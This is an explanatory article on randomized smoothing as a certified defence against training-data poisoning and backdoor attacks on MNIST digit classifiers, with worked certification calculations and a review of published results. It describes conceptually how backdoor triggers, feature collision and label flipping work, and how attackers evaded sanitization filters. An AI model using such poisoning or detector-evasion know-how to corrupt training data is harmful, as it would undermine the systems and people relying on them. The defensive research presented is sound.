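# Randomized smoothing against tampered training data, and why its certified radii are small

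## What does it mean to certify a prediction against a tampered training set?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a classifier's prediction would have stayed the same if someone had altered the input by a limited amount. Researchers first used it against altered test images, and since 2020 they have also used it against altered training sets. A classifier is a program that labels inputs, for instance by naming the handwritten digit in a picture. It learns to do this from a training set of labeled examples, so anyone who can change the examples or their labels can influence what it learns.

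In data poisoning, an attacker changes a training set so that the model trained on it makes the errors the attacker wants. Attackers can often get access to the training data easily. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that developers harvest much of their data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where an attacker can post corrupted files and wait for a scraper to collect them. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that if a system trains on what its users submit, an attacker may only need to open a user account.

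For example, an attacker could tamper with MNIST 1/7, the subset of the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits that contains only ones and sevens. The version that Steinhardt and colleagues used has 13,007 training images, each in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total). The bottom right corner of these images is always dark. Suppose the attacker takes a few of the ones, brightens a single pixel in that corner, and changes their labels to seven. The bright pixel then occurs only with the label seven, and a model can easily learn this connection. It will still label ordinary ones and sevens correctly, but it will label a one with the bright pixel as a seven.

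*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) carried out this attack on the full ten-digit MNIST, for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. On unmarked images, the poisoned networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and sometimes slightly lower. On marked images, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. A user who tested such a network only on clean images would not have noticed the attack. The attacker controlled the whole training process, which is a generous assumption, but Goldblum and colleagues report that another group obtained the effect in the same year without that control and with significantly fewer poisoned examples.

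### Backdoors, triggerless attacks and flipped labels

The bright pixel makes this a backdoor attack, in which the attacker poisons the training set so that the model assigns a target label to test inputs that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker has to alter both the training set and, later, the test input.

In a triggerless attack, the attacker changes training data but leaves the test input alone. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label the handwritten 1 on a particular cheque as a 7. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method for this called feature collision. The attacker slightly alters some training images of 7s so that the features a network extracts from them move close to those of the target image. The model then learns to label that whole neighbourhood, including the target, as 7. The altered images still look like 7s and are labelled 7, so a person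 who inspected the training set would find no wrong labels. Other triggerless attacks have no particular target and try to raise the error rate on all inputs.

Label flipping is the narrowest kind of triggerless attack. The attacker changes only the labels, not the images, for example by marking some of the ones as sevens. It deserves separate treatment because the defender has much less to protect. MNIST 1/7 has 13,007 labels but more than ten million pixels.

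### Why researchers wanted proofs

A natural first defence is data sanitization, which runs an anomaly detector over the training set, discards the examples it flags and trains on the rest. Such filters assume that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, a 2022 paper on robust training, identifies this assumption as their weak point.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such detectors. None of the older attacks they tried got past the detectors, so testing only those attacks would have made the detectors look sound. The researchers then designed attacks to evade the detectors. One technique was to place poisoned points close together, because a detector that looks for isolated points will not flag a point with near neighbours. Another was to write the detectors' rules into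 the attack as constraints and search for the most damaging data that satisfied them. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam filter on the Enron e-mail collection from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

Some defences against backdoors have also failed. Neural Cleanse tries to detect a trigger by reconstructing it from the finished model, but other researchers found that it missed triggers of different sizes, shapes or positions. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) cite this case in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. They expected a "cat-and-mouse game" like the one over altered test images, where stronger attacks had defeated most of the proposed heuristic defences.

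More testing cannot rule out a successful attack, because the number of possible attacks is practically unlimited and, as Steinhardt and colleagues argue, success against the known ones permits no conclusion about the next. A proof can cover every attack up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it guarantees nothing about larger ones.

### A guarantee for one prediction

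One kind of guarantee bounds the average error on test data. Steinhardt and colleagues computed such a bound for a defender who removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier, under any attack that adds a given share of poisoned data. For MNIST 1/7, with 30% poisoned data added, the upper bound on the test error was 7%, and the worst attack they tried reached 4%. These figures are for an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%. The bounds also rely on approximations, including the assumption that the training set is large enough for training error and test error to agree.

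If the 7% bound holds, up to 70 of 1,000 test digits may be misclassified, and the bound doesn't identify which ones. That is adequate for sorting mail in bulk, but of little use to a person whose cheque the attacker has targeted, because one error in a thousand barely changes the average error rate.

A pointwise certificate guarantees that the label given to one test input would have been the same after any tampering with the training data up to a stated size. The term comes from *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, a post about that work, Rosenfeld (2020) suggests loan and parole decisions as the natural use, where one wants to be sure that nobody arranged a particular outcome by tampering with the data.

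The certificate guarantees that tampering within a set limit would not change the prediction. Rosenfeld states explicitly that this differs from guaranteeing the prediction is correct. A model may label a badly written 1 as a 7, and the certificate for that answer can still be valid. It then shows that tampering within the limit did not cause the mistake.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

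The certified radius of a prediction is the largest amount of tampering that has been proved not to change it. For now, we can measure tampering by the number of altered entries in the training set, where an entry is one pixel or one label. A radius of 2 then means that changing up to two entries, to any values, would not change the prediction.

Researchers judge a method on a whole test set by its certified accuracy at a given attack size, which is the fraction of test inputs that the method classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Five invented test images show how the count works.

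| Test image | True label | Predicted label | Certified radius | Counts towards certified accuracy for attacks of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 4 | none |
| E | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

With no attack, four of the five images count, so certified accuracy is 80%. It falls to 60% for an attack on one entry, 40% for two, 20% for three and zero for four. Image D has the largest radius in the table but never counts, because its label is wrong. Certified accuracy never rises as the attack grows, so it means little without the attack size.

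A user normally has only the training set they received, which may already have been tampered with. The certificate still applies because distance is symmetric. If an attacker altered at most two entries of the honest set, the honest set is at most two entries away from the user's set. A certified radius of 2 around the user's set therefore includes the honest set, so training on the honest set would have given the same label.

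### How large is a change?

Every certificate needs a measure of how much the training set was changed, and the literature mostly uses two. Both are computed from δ, the list of changes, which has one number δⱼ for each entry. The L0 norm is the number of entries changed by any amount. The L2 norm, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), also depends on the size of each change.

Suppose the pixel values in an MNIST image run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Turning one black pixel white is a change with an L0 norm and an L2 norm of 1. Turning a two-by-two black patch white gives an L0 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.05, which a viewer might hardly notice, gives an L0 norm of 784 but an L2 norm of only 1.4. Small patches with strong contrast therefore have a small L0 norm, while faint changes spread over the whole image have a small L2 norm.

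A training set can be treated as a list of pixel values, like a single image but much longer. The MNIST 1/7 training images contain 10,197,488 pixels in total, and the norm is computed over all of them together, so changes to different images add up. If the attacker changes one pixel by 1 in each of ten images of the digit 1, the L0 norm of the changes is 10 and the L2 norm is √10, or about 3.2. If the attacker does this to 130 images, 1% of the training set, the norms are 130 and about 11.4. In general, repeating the same change in k images multiplies the L0 norm by k and the L2 norm by √k.

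A measure of tampering should also count changed labels. Wang and colleagues use the L0 norm, summed over the training pixels, the training labels and the pixels of the test image. L0 suits labels well because a label is a category, so it has either changed or not. By this count, the backdoor with ten poisoned ones totals 21 changes: ten training pixels, ten labels, and the one pixel that the attacker must brighten in the test image. With 130 poisoned ones, the total is 261.

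Both norms compare two training sets of equal length entry by entry, so they describe changes to existing examples. An attacker who makes such changes may not be the right one to worry about. Steinhardt and colleagues let their attacker add examples but not modify existing ones, reasoning that systems constantly take in new data, while an attacker would have to break into the system to change old data.

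### Randomized smoothing before it reached the training set

Randomized smoothing began as a defence against adversarial examples, which are test images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. This attack does not involve the training data. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a defence that makes many copies of the test image, adds fresh random noise to each, and uses an ordinary classifier to label every copy. It then returns the most common label. The noise is far larger than the changes the defence is meant to resist, so two nearly identical images produce nearly the same mixture of votes. If the winning label leads by a clear margin, a small change to the image cannot overturn it, and a larger margin gives a larger certified radius.

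Earlier researchers had proposed similar voting schemes as heuristics, without proofs. The first guarantee used mathematics from differential privacy, a theory of how to keep a computation from depending too much on any one item of data. Cohen and colleagues then derived the largest L2 radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone when the noise is Gaussian (drawn from a bell curve). On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, they certified 49% of test images as correct under any change of L2 norm below 0.5, and 37% under changes below 1.0. A change of norm 1.0 could move one pixel across its full range of 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so, as Rosenfeld explains, other functions can take the classifier's place, including one that takes in a training set, trains a model on it and returns a prediction.

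Here and in every later use, the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes the radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change that would alter the prediction. That change may lie just outside the radius, as it always does when the underlying classifier is linear, or much further away. Image C in the table has a radius of 0 but might still withstand a good deal of tampering. Showing that a prediction is unsafe requires an attack that changes it.

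## How does adding noise to the training data produce a guarantee?

In early 2020, three groups working in parallel extended randomized smoothing from the test image to the training set. They smoothed the whole process of training and prediction instead of just the classifier. This process can be treated as one function that takes a training set and a test image and returns a label, which Wang and colleagues call the base function. A tampered training set is then an altered input to that function.

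The smoothed prediction is the label that the base function returns most often when random noise is added to its inputs. That label's vote share is the probability that the base function returns it under the noise. Changing one entry in the training set may turn the base function's answer from 1 to 7, but the vote share changes only gradually, as it does for noisy copies of a single image.

The three groups add noise to different things. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* flips training labels at random. Wang and colleagues add noise to the training pixels, the training labels and the test image. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise to the training images and leave the labels unchanged.

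The certificate can only cover changes to entries that receive noise. If an attacker changes a label that receives no noise, anyone can tell from that label whether a noisy copy came from the honest or the tampered set. Weber and colleagues prove that certification is impossible whenever the noisy copies of the two sets can never coincide. For example, noise drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1 can't certify a pixel change larger than 1.

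### From noisy copies to a vote

Suppose a user has received the MNIST 1/7 training set, with every pixel rounded to black or white, and wants to certify the label of one test image. Wang and colleagues' scheme would work as follows.

1. Make a noisy copy of the training set. Each pixel and each label keeps its value with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1, independently of all the others.
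2. Train a model from scratch on this copy.
3. Flip the pixels of the test image at the same rate and record the label that the model gives it.
4. Repeat the first three steps N times with fresh noise. Wang and colleagues used N = 10,000.
5. Count the votes. The most common label is the smoothed prediction.
6. From the count, compute a lower bound on the true vote share.
7. Find the largest number of changed entries that a vote share of this size is certain to withstand. That number is the certified radius.

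On the full MNIST 1/7 training set, the first step would flip about a million pixels and 1,300 labels in every copy. The method usually certifies changes to only one or two entries.

The user needs to train the N models only once, because the same models can vote on every test image. Training them still takes far more computation than any other step.

### How low could the vote share fall?

The last step needs a proof. Suppose the label 1 has a vote share of 0.95 and 7 has the remaining 0.05. Would 1 still have won if the user had started from a training set that was identical except for one pixel, which was white instead of black?

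The user could train another 10,000 models to find out, but there are more than ten million such sets, one for each pixel, and about fifty trillion that differ in two pixels. A proof has to cover all of them using only the votes the user already has.

We can sort the noisy copies into two groups, according to the value that the disputed pixel ends up with.

| Disputed pixel in the noisy copy | Probability if the user starts from the received set (pixel black) | Probability if the user starts from the other set (pixel white) |
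|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| White | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Within each group, the rest of the noisy copy has the same distribution whichever set the user starts from. Switching to the other set therefore makes every copy with a white pixel nine times as likely and every copy with a black pixel one ninth as likely. The frequency of the votes from these copies changes by the same factor.

The user knows that 5% of the votes are for 7, but not which copies they come from. In the worst case, they all come from copies with a white pixel. These are 10% of all copies, so half of them would produce a 7. If the user had started from the other set, 90% of the copies would have a white pixel, and half of those, or 45% of all copies, would produce a 7. The label 1 would still get at least 55% of the vote, so the prediction is certified against this change.

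With a vote share of 0.94, the same calculation gives 9 × 0.06 = 0.54 for the label 7, so the label 1 could lose. The two labels tie when 7 starts with a share of 0.5/9, or about 0.056. Certifying one changed pixel therefore requires a vote share above 0.944. The calculation doesn't depend on the pixel's position or original colour, so the result holds for every pixel in the training set.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about statistical tests, implies that no other arrangement of the votes is worse. The lemma applies here to an observer who sees one noisy copy and has to say which of the two training sets it came from. The observer could train a model on the copy and answer "the other set" whenever the model labels the test image 7. If the copy came from the received set, this rule gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

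According to the lemma, the best rule with a given rate of false alarms uses the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more likely the copy is under the other set than under the received one. The rule chooses the other set for the copies with the highest ratios, up to the permitted rate of false alarms. With 5% false alarms, the best rule detects the other set 45% of the time. The rule based on the trained model can't do better, so the models can't predict 7 more than 45% of the time. Weber and colleagues state their general theorem in these terms. With two labels, a prediction is safe if the best test with that rate of false alarms would miss the tampering more than half the time.

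*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the worst case as the "least robust model", which gives the winning label to inputs that the noise is likely to produce from the original data and unlikely to produce from the tampered data. In the example, this would be a learner whose votes for 7 all depended on one pixel in one training image. Real learners seldom behave like that, but the vote count alone is not enough to rule it out.

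### Two and three changed pixels

If the other training set differs in two pixels, the votes that can increase the most come from noisy copies in which both pixels have that set's values. The chance of getting such a copy is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 from the received set and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from the other set, so these votes can become 81 times as frequent. The losing share must therefore stay below 0.5/81, or about 0.0062, which requires a winning share above 0.9938.

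With three changed pixels, the two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.729, the factor is 729, and the required vote share is 0.99931. For r changed pixels, the condition is

p > 1 − ½ · (1/9)^r.

| Changed entries | Possible growth of the losing share | Vote share must exceed | Losing votes per 10,000 must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 0.944 | 556 |
| 2 | 81 times | 0.9938 | 62 |
| 3 | 729 times | 0.99931 | 6.9 |
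| 4 | 6,561 times | 0.999924 | 0.8 |

The short formula works for up to six changed pixels. With seven or more, fewer than half of the other set's noisy copies have all the tampered values, so the calculation must also include copies with only some of them.

Lee, Yuan and colleagues developed this kind of certificate for noise on test images in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), and Wang and colleagues adopted it. The algorithm assigns the winning label first to the copies most typical of the received set, then to the next most typical, until it has used up that label's vote share.

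For two pixels, copies in which at most one pixel has flipped make up 0.99 of the received set's copies but only 0.19 of the other set's. The winning label needs another 0.31 to reach half the vote on the other set. This can only come from copies in which both pixels have flipped, which are 81 times rarer under the received set, so they add 0.31/81 = 0.0038 to the label's share there. The total is again 0.9938.

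Because MNIST 1/7 has only two labels, changing a label counts the same as changing a training pixel. Changing a pixel in the test image also counts the same. A radius of 2 therefore covers one changed training pixel plus either one changed label or one changed pixel in the test image.

The calculation is much less favourable for ordinary greyscale pixels, which have 256 possible values. Under the noise that Wang and colleagues define, a pixel keeps its value with probability 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread over the 255 other values. By changing a pixel to a chosen value, an attacker raises the probability of that value after noise from 0.1/255 to 0.9, so votes that depend on it can become 2,295 times as frequent. Certifying a prediction against a single changed pixel then takes a vote share above 0.99978. In their experiment, Wang and colleagues rounded the pixels to black and white,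 which they describe as a simplification.

### Why untouched pixels drop out

The thresholds don't depend on the size of the training set. They are the same for 100 images as for 13,007, even though the larger set has 130 times as many pixels that the noise can flip.

The noise acts on each entry separately, so the probability of a particular noisy copy is a product with one factor per entry, either 0.9 if the entry kept its value or 0.1 if it flipped. An entry that the attacker left alone has the same value in both training sets, so it contributes the same factor to both products and cancels out of the likelihood ratio, which therefore depends only on the changed entries.

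Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, used this to simplify the computation. If r entries differ, they only had to count how many of those r the noise had flipped, which gives r + 1 groups of noisy copies. Lee and colleagues had sorted the copies by the number of flips among all the entries, so the number of groups could grow with the square of the input size. Their computation took less than a second per noise level and radius on MNIST images. It took around four days on ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 entries each, and the MNIST 1/7 training set has more than ten million entries.

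The size of the training set still matters indirectly. A prediction can be certified only if models trained on heavily corrupted copies of the data agree on it almost all the time, and the proof does not show whether they will.

### From a count to a vote share

The thresholds apply to the true vote share, which is the average over every possible draw of the noise. The user has only the votes of N models. If 9,950 of 10,000 models answer 1, the observed share is 0.995, which could by chance be slightly higher than the true share.

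Wang and colleagues handle this with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound a probability from a count. The user first chooses an acceptable chance of error α, here 0.1%. The lower bound is the vote share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α. If the winning label has n of the N votes, the bound is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters n and N − n + 1.

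For 9,950 votes out of 10,000, the lower bound is about 0.9924. The observed share would be enough to certify two changed entries, but the bound is enough for only one. The user would need about 9,962 votes to certify two.

A lower bound is safe to use because a smaller vote share before tampering can only lower the guaranteed share afterwards. The user may certify too little, but the probability of certifying too much is at most α. If the lower bound is one half or less, the method gives no certificate.

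When all N models agree, the bound is α^(1/N), as Cohen and colleagues note. For 10,000 models this is 0.999309, just short of the 0.999314 needed to certify three changed entries, so a larger radius would require more models.

Cohen and colleagues also warn against carelessly using the same votes to choose the winning label and to estimate its share. They used 100 noisy copies to pick a label and a separate batch of 100,000 to bound its share. Wang and colleagues describe using a single batch for both. With two labels, sharing a batch makes little difference because it can at most double the chance of error.

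Certificates need a further correction when the same models vote on many test images. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of wrong certificates among 1,000 is up to one. To be 99.9% confident that all of them hold, Wang and colleagues divide α by the number of test images. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it is valid even though the certificates share the same models. With 1,000 test images, each certificate gets an α of one in a million, and the bound for 10,000 unanimous votes falls from 0.9993 to 0.9986.

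### The radius under Gaussian noise

With greyscale images, the user can instead add to each pixel a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For two labels, the certified radius is then

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is the lower bound on the vote share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve lies below Φ⁻¹(p). For vote shares of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, 2.33 and 3.09, so the radius grows very slowly as the vote share approaches 1.

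The formula follows from the same comparison of two training sets. A training set can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel, over ten million in total. Tampering moves the point by a distance ‖δ‖, the L2 norm of the changes. Adding noise surrounds the original and tampered points with clouds of noisy copies that have the same shape. Along the line between the points, each cloud is a bell curve of width σ, and the centres of the curves are ‖δ‖ apart. The clouds are identical in every direction perpendicular to that line, so those directions cancel out, as the untouched pixels did.

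The best test therefore looks only at how far a noisy copy lies along this line. In the worst case, the losing votes all come from the copies furthest towards the tampered set, beyond a cut-off at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the received set. If tampering moves the centre of the cloud to the cut-off, half of the copies lie beyond it and the losing label ties with the winning one. The winning label stays ahead if the centre moves less than that.

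The proof that Cohen and colleagues gave for a single image applies without change to a whole training set, because it doesn't matter what the dimensions stand for. Weber and colleagues state the result for n training images with changes δ₁, …, δₙ. For two labels, the prediction is certified as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The guarantee uses the L2 norm because independent Gaussian noise with the same σ in every pixel has the same distribution in every direction. Only the L2 length of the attacker's total change to the training data matters, whether the change is concentrated in one image or spread over thousands.

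For example, if σ is 1 and the vote share is 0.99, the radius R is 2.33. The guarantee then covers an attacker who turns one black pixel white in each of five images, a change with norm √5 ≈ 2.24, but not in six, where the norm is √6 ≈ 2.45. If the attacker adds the same trigger to r images, the guarantee holds only if the trigger's norm is below R/√r. With 100 poisoned images, that limit is 0.23, less than a quarter of the change from black to white in one pixel.

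With more than two labels, the user can also estimate an upper bound on the runner-up's vote share. The radius is then σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the lower bound on the top label's vote share and Φ⁻¹ of this upper bound. Without the runner-up estimate, the two-label formula is still valid but may give a smaller radius than necessary.

For black-and-white images, the certificate for flipped pixels is stronger than the Gaussian one. Lee and colleagues point out that adding Gaussian noise to such an image and rounding each pixel back to black or white amounts to flipping pixels at random. A σ of 0.39 corresponds to a flip probability of 0.1. Certifying one changed pixel at this noise level requires a vote share of 0.9948 under the Gaussian formula, but only 0.944 under the flip calculation. The Gaussian threshold is higher because the formula must also hold for functions that depend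 on the exact shade of grey, which rounding removes.

Lee and colleagues measured the difference on black-and-white MNIST, with noise on the test image only. For one network trained with flip noise, the flip certificate gave a certified accuracy of 92.1% against one changed pixel and 53.9% against three. The Gaussian certificate for the same network gave 83.0% and 27.2%.

### A simpler but looser bound

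*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* also quotes a general bound that avoids sorting the noisy copies into groups. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are by averaging the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The smoothed prediction cannot change if the divergence between the two noise distributions is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)).

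For entries that flip with probability q, each changed entry adds (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q) to the divergence. The untouched entries add nothing. The certified radius is therefore the largest whole number r that satisfies

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

With q = 0.1, we can compare this with the exact thresholds.

| Changed entries | Vote share needed, exact calculation | Vote share needed, Kullback–Leibler bound |
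|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.9925 |
| 2 | 0.9938 | 0.99978 |
| 3 | 0.99931 | 0.999993 |

The simpler bound can certify one change only if at most 74 of 10,000 votes are losing votes, while the exact calculation can certify it with up to 555. The simpler bound is looser because it compares the two distributions using a single average, while the exact calculation uses the likelihood ratio of every group of copies.

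The paper reports that the exact method certifies about twice as many label flips for the same vote share. The gain is somewhat smaller for the pixels in this example, where the exact method certifies one, three and five changes and the simpler bound certifies one, two and three. But the simpler bound takes only a single line of arithmetic, whereas the exact thresholds can require a lot of computation in advance.

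### What the proof assumes

The noise must have a known distribution, and the user must draw it independently of the attacker's changes. The attacker may know the flip probability and every detail of the training method, but must not know the actual flips before choosing the changes. The calculation for flipped pixels also requires the noise to act on each pixel separately. If all the pixels in an image flipped together, an observer could use the untouched pixels to work out whether the noise had flipped the pixel the attacker may have changed, so the untouched pixels would no longer cancel out of the calculation.

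The training procedure must also stay fixed. The base function includes everything that happens between receiving the data and giving the label, so the user has to repeat all of it on each noisy copy. If an engineer tries several network designs on the received training set, picks the best, and only then adds noise, the attacker could have influenced that choice, and the certificate would not cover it. The engineer can avoid this by fixing part of the model in advance, using data the attacker cannot reach. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* does this in its MNIST 1/7 experiment, where the network that extracts image features was trained on the other eight digits.

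Training can involve randomness, for instance in a network's starting weights. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers random functions as well as deterministic ones, provided that the base function accounts for any way the randomness depends on the tampering.

The proof assumes nothing else about the model. It holds for a neural network, a nearest-neighbour rule or a program whose workings are unknown, and it doesn't require training to converge or find a good solution. It also makes no assumption about the data, unlike the bound that Steinhardt and colleagues computed for average test error. A certificate would be valid even if the images were random pixels, although the models' predictions would probably disagree too much to produce one.

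### Starting from a poisoned set

The certificate also holds if the user starts from the poisoned set, because the proof treats the two training sets alike. The likelihood ratios depend only on how many entries differ between the sets for flip noise, and only on the distance between the sets for Gaussian noise. Both quantities are the same whichever set comes first.

Weber and colleagues write their theorem for this situation. The user measures the vote share on the poisoned training set, for a test image that already contains the trigger. If the changes to the training images are within the radius, the smoothed prediction for that test image would have been the same without them. The method adds no noise to the labels, so the theorem assumes they are identical in both training sets and does not cover the effect of labels the attacker changed.

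The symmetry depends on using the same noise for every value. Bojchevski and colleagues also study noise that flips ones and zeros at different rates, which suits data that is mostly zeros, such as the connections in a social network. Turning a zero into a one is then not equivalent to turning a one into a zero, so they certify the two kinds of change separately. Anyone reasoning from a poisoned set back to the honest one must swap the two kinds, because an entry the attacker added has to be deleted to recover the honest set.

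Even with symmetric noise, the honest and poisoned training sets can have different certified radii. Suppose the honest set gives a radius of 2 and the attacker changes two entries. The smoothed prediction stays the same, but its vote share may drop to just above one half. A user who computes the radius from the poisoned set would then get 0. Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness for test images. An attacker who stays within the radius can't change the smoothed prediction, but may push the vote so close to a tie that the procedure often declines to answer.

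## What was certified on MNIST when an attacker changes single pixels?

Wang and colleagues tested their scheme in February 2020 on a very small problem. They drew 100 images at random from MNIST 1/7 for training and another 1,000 for testing, and rounded every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier was a two-layer neural network. They flipped each pixel and label with probability 0.1, trained 10,000 networks and set the confidence level at 99.9%.

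Wang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 36%, or about 360 of the 1,000 test digits, against an attacker who makes at most two changes.

On average, the noise flipped 7,840 of the 78,400 pixels in each network's 100 training images, 10 of the 100 labels, and 78 of the 784 pixels in the test image. Despite this heavy noise, the networks' majority vote was 98% accurate without an attack, according to *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022), a paper on a later method.

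Certified accuracy falls from 98% with no changes to 36% with two. At three it must be zero, since even 10,000 unanimous votes fall just short. The drop is steep because two changes require about 9,962 matching votes, so a digit that 99% of the networks classified correctly would not be certified. The requirement rises to about 9,973 if the researchers divided the permitted error among the 1,000 test images.

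The smoothed classifier therefore labeled roughly 620 test digits correctly without certifying them against two changes. Wang and colleagues did not attack the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these predictions two changes could have overturned.

### What an attacker can do with two changes

The attacker can change up to two entries among 78,400 training pixels, 100 training labels and 784 test pixels, 79,284 entries in total. Each certificate covers all of the roughly 3.1 billion possible pairs. The limit of two applies to training and test data combined, so a backdoor attack, which changes both, reaches it quickly.

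| Attack | Training pixels | Labels | Test pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip two training labels | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Change two pixels in the test image | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One-pixel trigger in one training image that already has the target label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One-pixel trigger in one relabelled training image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One-pixel trigger in ten images that already have the target label | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
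| One-pixel trigger in ten relabelled images | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| Two-by-two trigger in ten relabelled images | 40 | 10 | 4 | 54 |

Only the first three attacks fit within the budget. The standard backdoor, which changes the label, exceeds it even with one poisoned image and a one-pixel trigger. With ten poisoned images, it needs more than ten times the budget. The certificate covers a backdoor only if the attacker marks one pixel in one training image and keeps that image's label.

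The threat model does let the attacker pick a different pair of entries for each test image, and the 36% would still hold.

### Feasible in theory

Wang and colleagues concluded that randomized smoothing can in theory certify predictions against backdoors, but that existing smoothing methods with additive noise have "limited effectiveness". The experiment supports both conclusions.

Randomized smoothing did produce valid certificates against an attacker who can change training images, labels and the test image together. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) credits the paper with the first step towards certified defences against backdoors.

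To rule out the effect of two changes, the user had to make nearly 8,000 random ones in every copy of the data. Even then, about a third of the predictions got a guarantee that was too small to cover an ordinary backdoor. Wang and colleagues called for new theory and techniques to fix this, not more computing power or better tuning. *Backdoor Learning* reports that Weber and colleagues also found that applying randomized smoothing directly, as Wang and colleagues had, doesn't give high bounds.

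Later methods certify more. One of them, BagFlip, combines this kind of noise with random subsampling of the training set. But *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) still describes randomized smoothing as largely unexplored against attacks that change both the training data and the test input, with existing approaches limited to specific threat models and discrete data.

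### What the simplifications did to the result

The experiment used black-and-white pixels, two classes and 100 training images. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much each choice affected the result, so what follows is inference, mostly from the noise probabilities.

Rounding the pixels made the largest difference. With 256 shades of grey and the same noise, certified accuracy against even one changed pixel would have been zero, because a unanimous vote of 10,000 networks falls short of the threshold. Certifying one test image against a one-pixel change would have required about 31,700 networks, all in agreement.

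Rounding doesn't weaken the guarantee, provided the user always rounds the images before adding noise. An attacker who changes one grey pixel by any amount can flip at most one rounded pixel, and flips none if the value stays on the same side of 0.5. A radius of 2 on the rounded images therefore also covers any change to two grey pixels. Rounding loses little information for handwritten digits, which remain legible in black and white, but photographs would lose much more.

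Having only two classes made labels easier to protect. With all ten digits, the 0.1 probability that noise changes a label would be split among nine wrong digits, about 0.011 each. An attacker who changed a label to a chosen digit would raise the probability of that digit after noise from 0.011 to 0.9, a factor of 81, which is the same as for changing two black-and-white pixels. With 10,000 networks, the user could certify two changed pixels or one changed label, but not one of each. Telling ones from sevens is also easier than telling ten digits apart, so the networks would probably have disagreed more often on the full set.

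With a larger training set, more than 36% of the test digits would probably have reached a radius of 2, because the networks would have agreed more often. A network trained on thousands of noisy sevens can average out much of the noise, which is harder with about fifty.

None would have reached 3, however, so the guarantee would have covered a smaller share of a larger training set. Two labels are 2% of a training set of 100 images, but only 0.015% of the full 13,007. An attacker who can poison a fixed share of the data gains more from a larger set than the user does.

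Wang and colleagues do not explain why they used only 100 images. Training 10,000 networks on a larger set would have taken much longer, and computing the thresholds was also difficult. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the table of certified radii for the full ten-digit MNIST would take about 8,000 terabytes of memory, and conclude that the method is infeasible on that dataset. Bojchevski and colleagues' shortcut should remove most of that difficulty.

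### A second run on the full training set

Three of the four original researchers published the closest thing to a replication a few months later. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) used randomized smoothing as a baseline for bagging, a new method that trains each voting model on a small random sample of the training set. They ran both methods on MNIST 1/7, using all 13,007 training images and 2,163 test images, with 1,000 models for each method. Because they were studying triggerless attacks, they added noise only to the training set.

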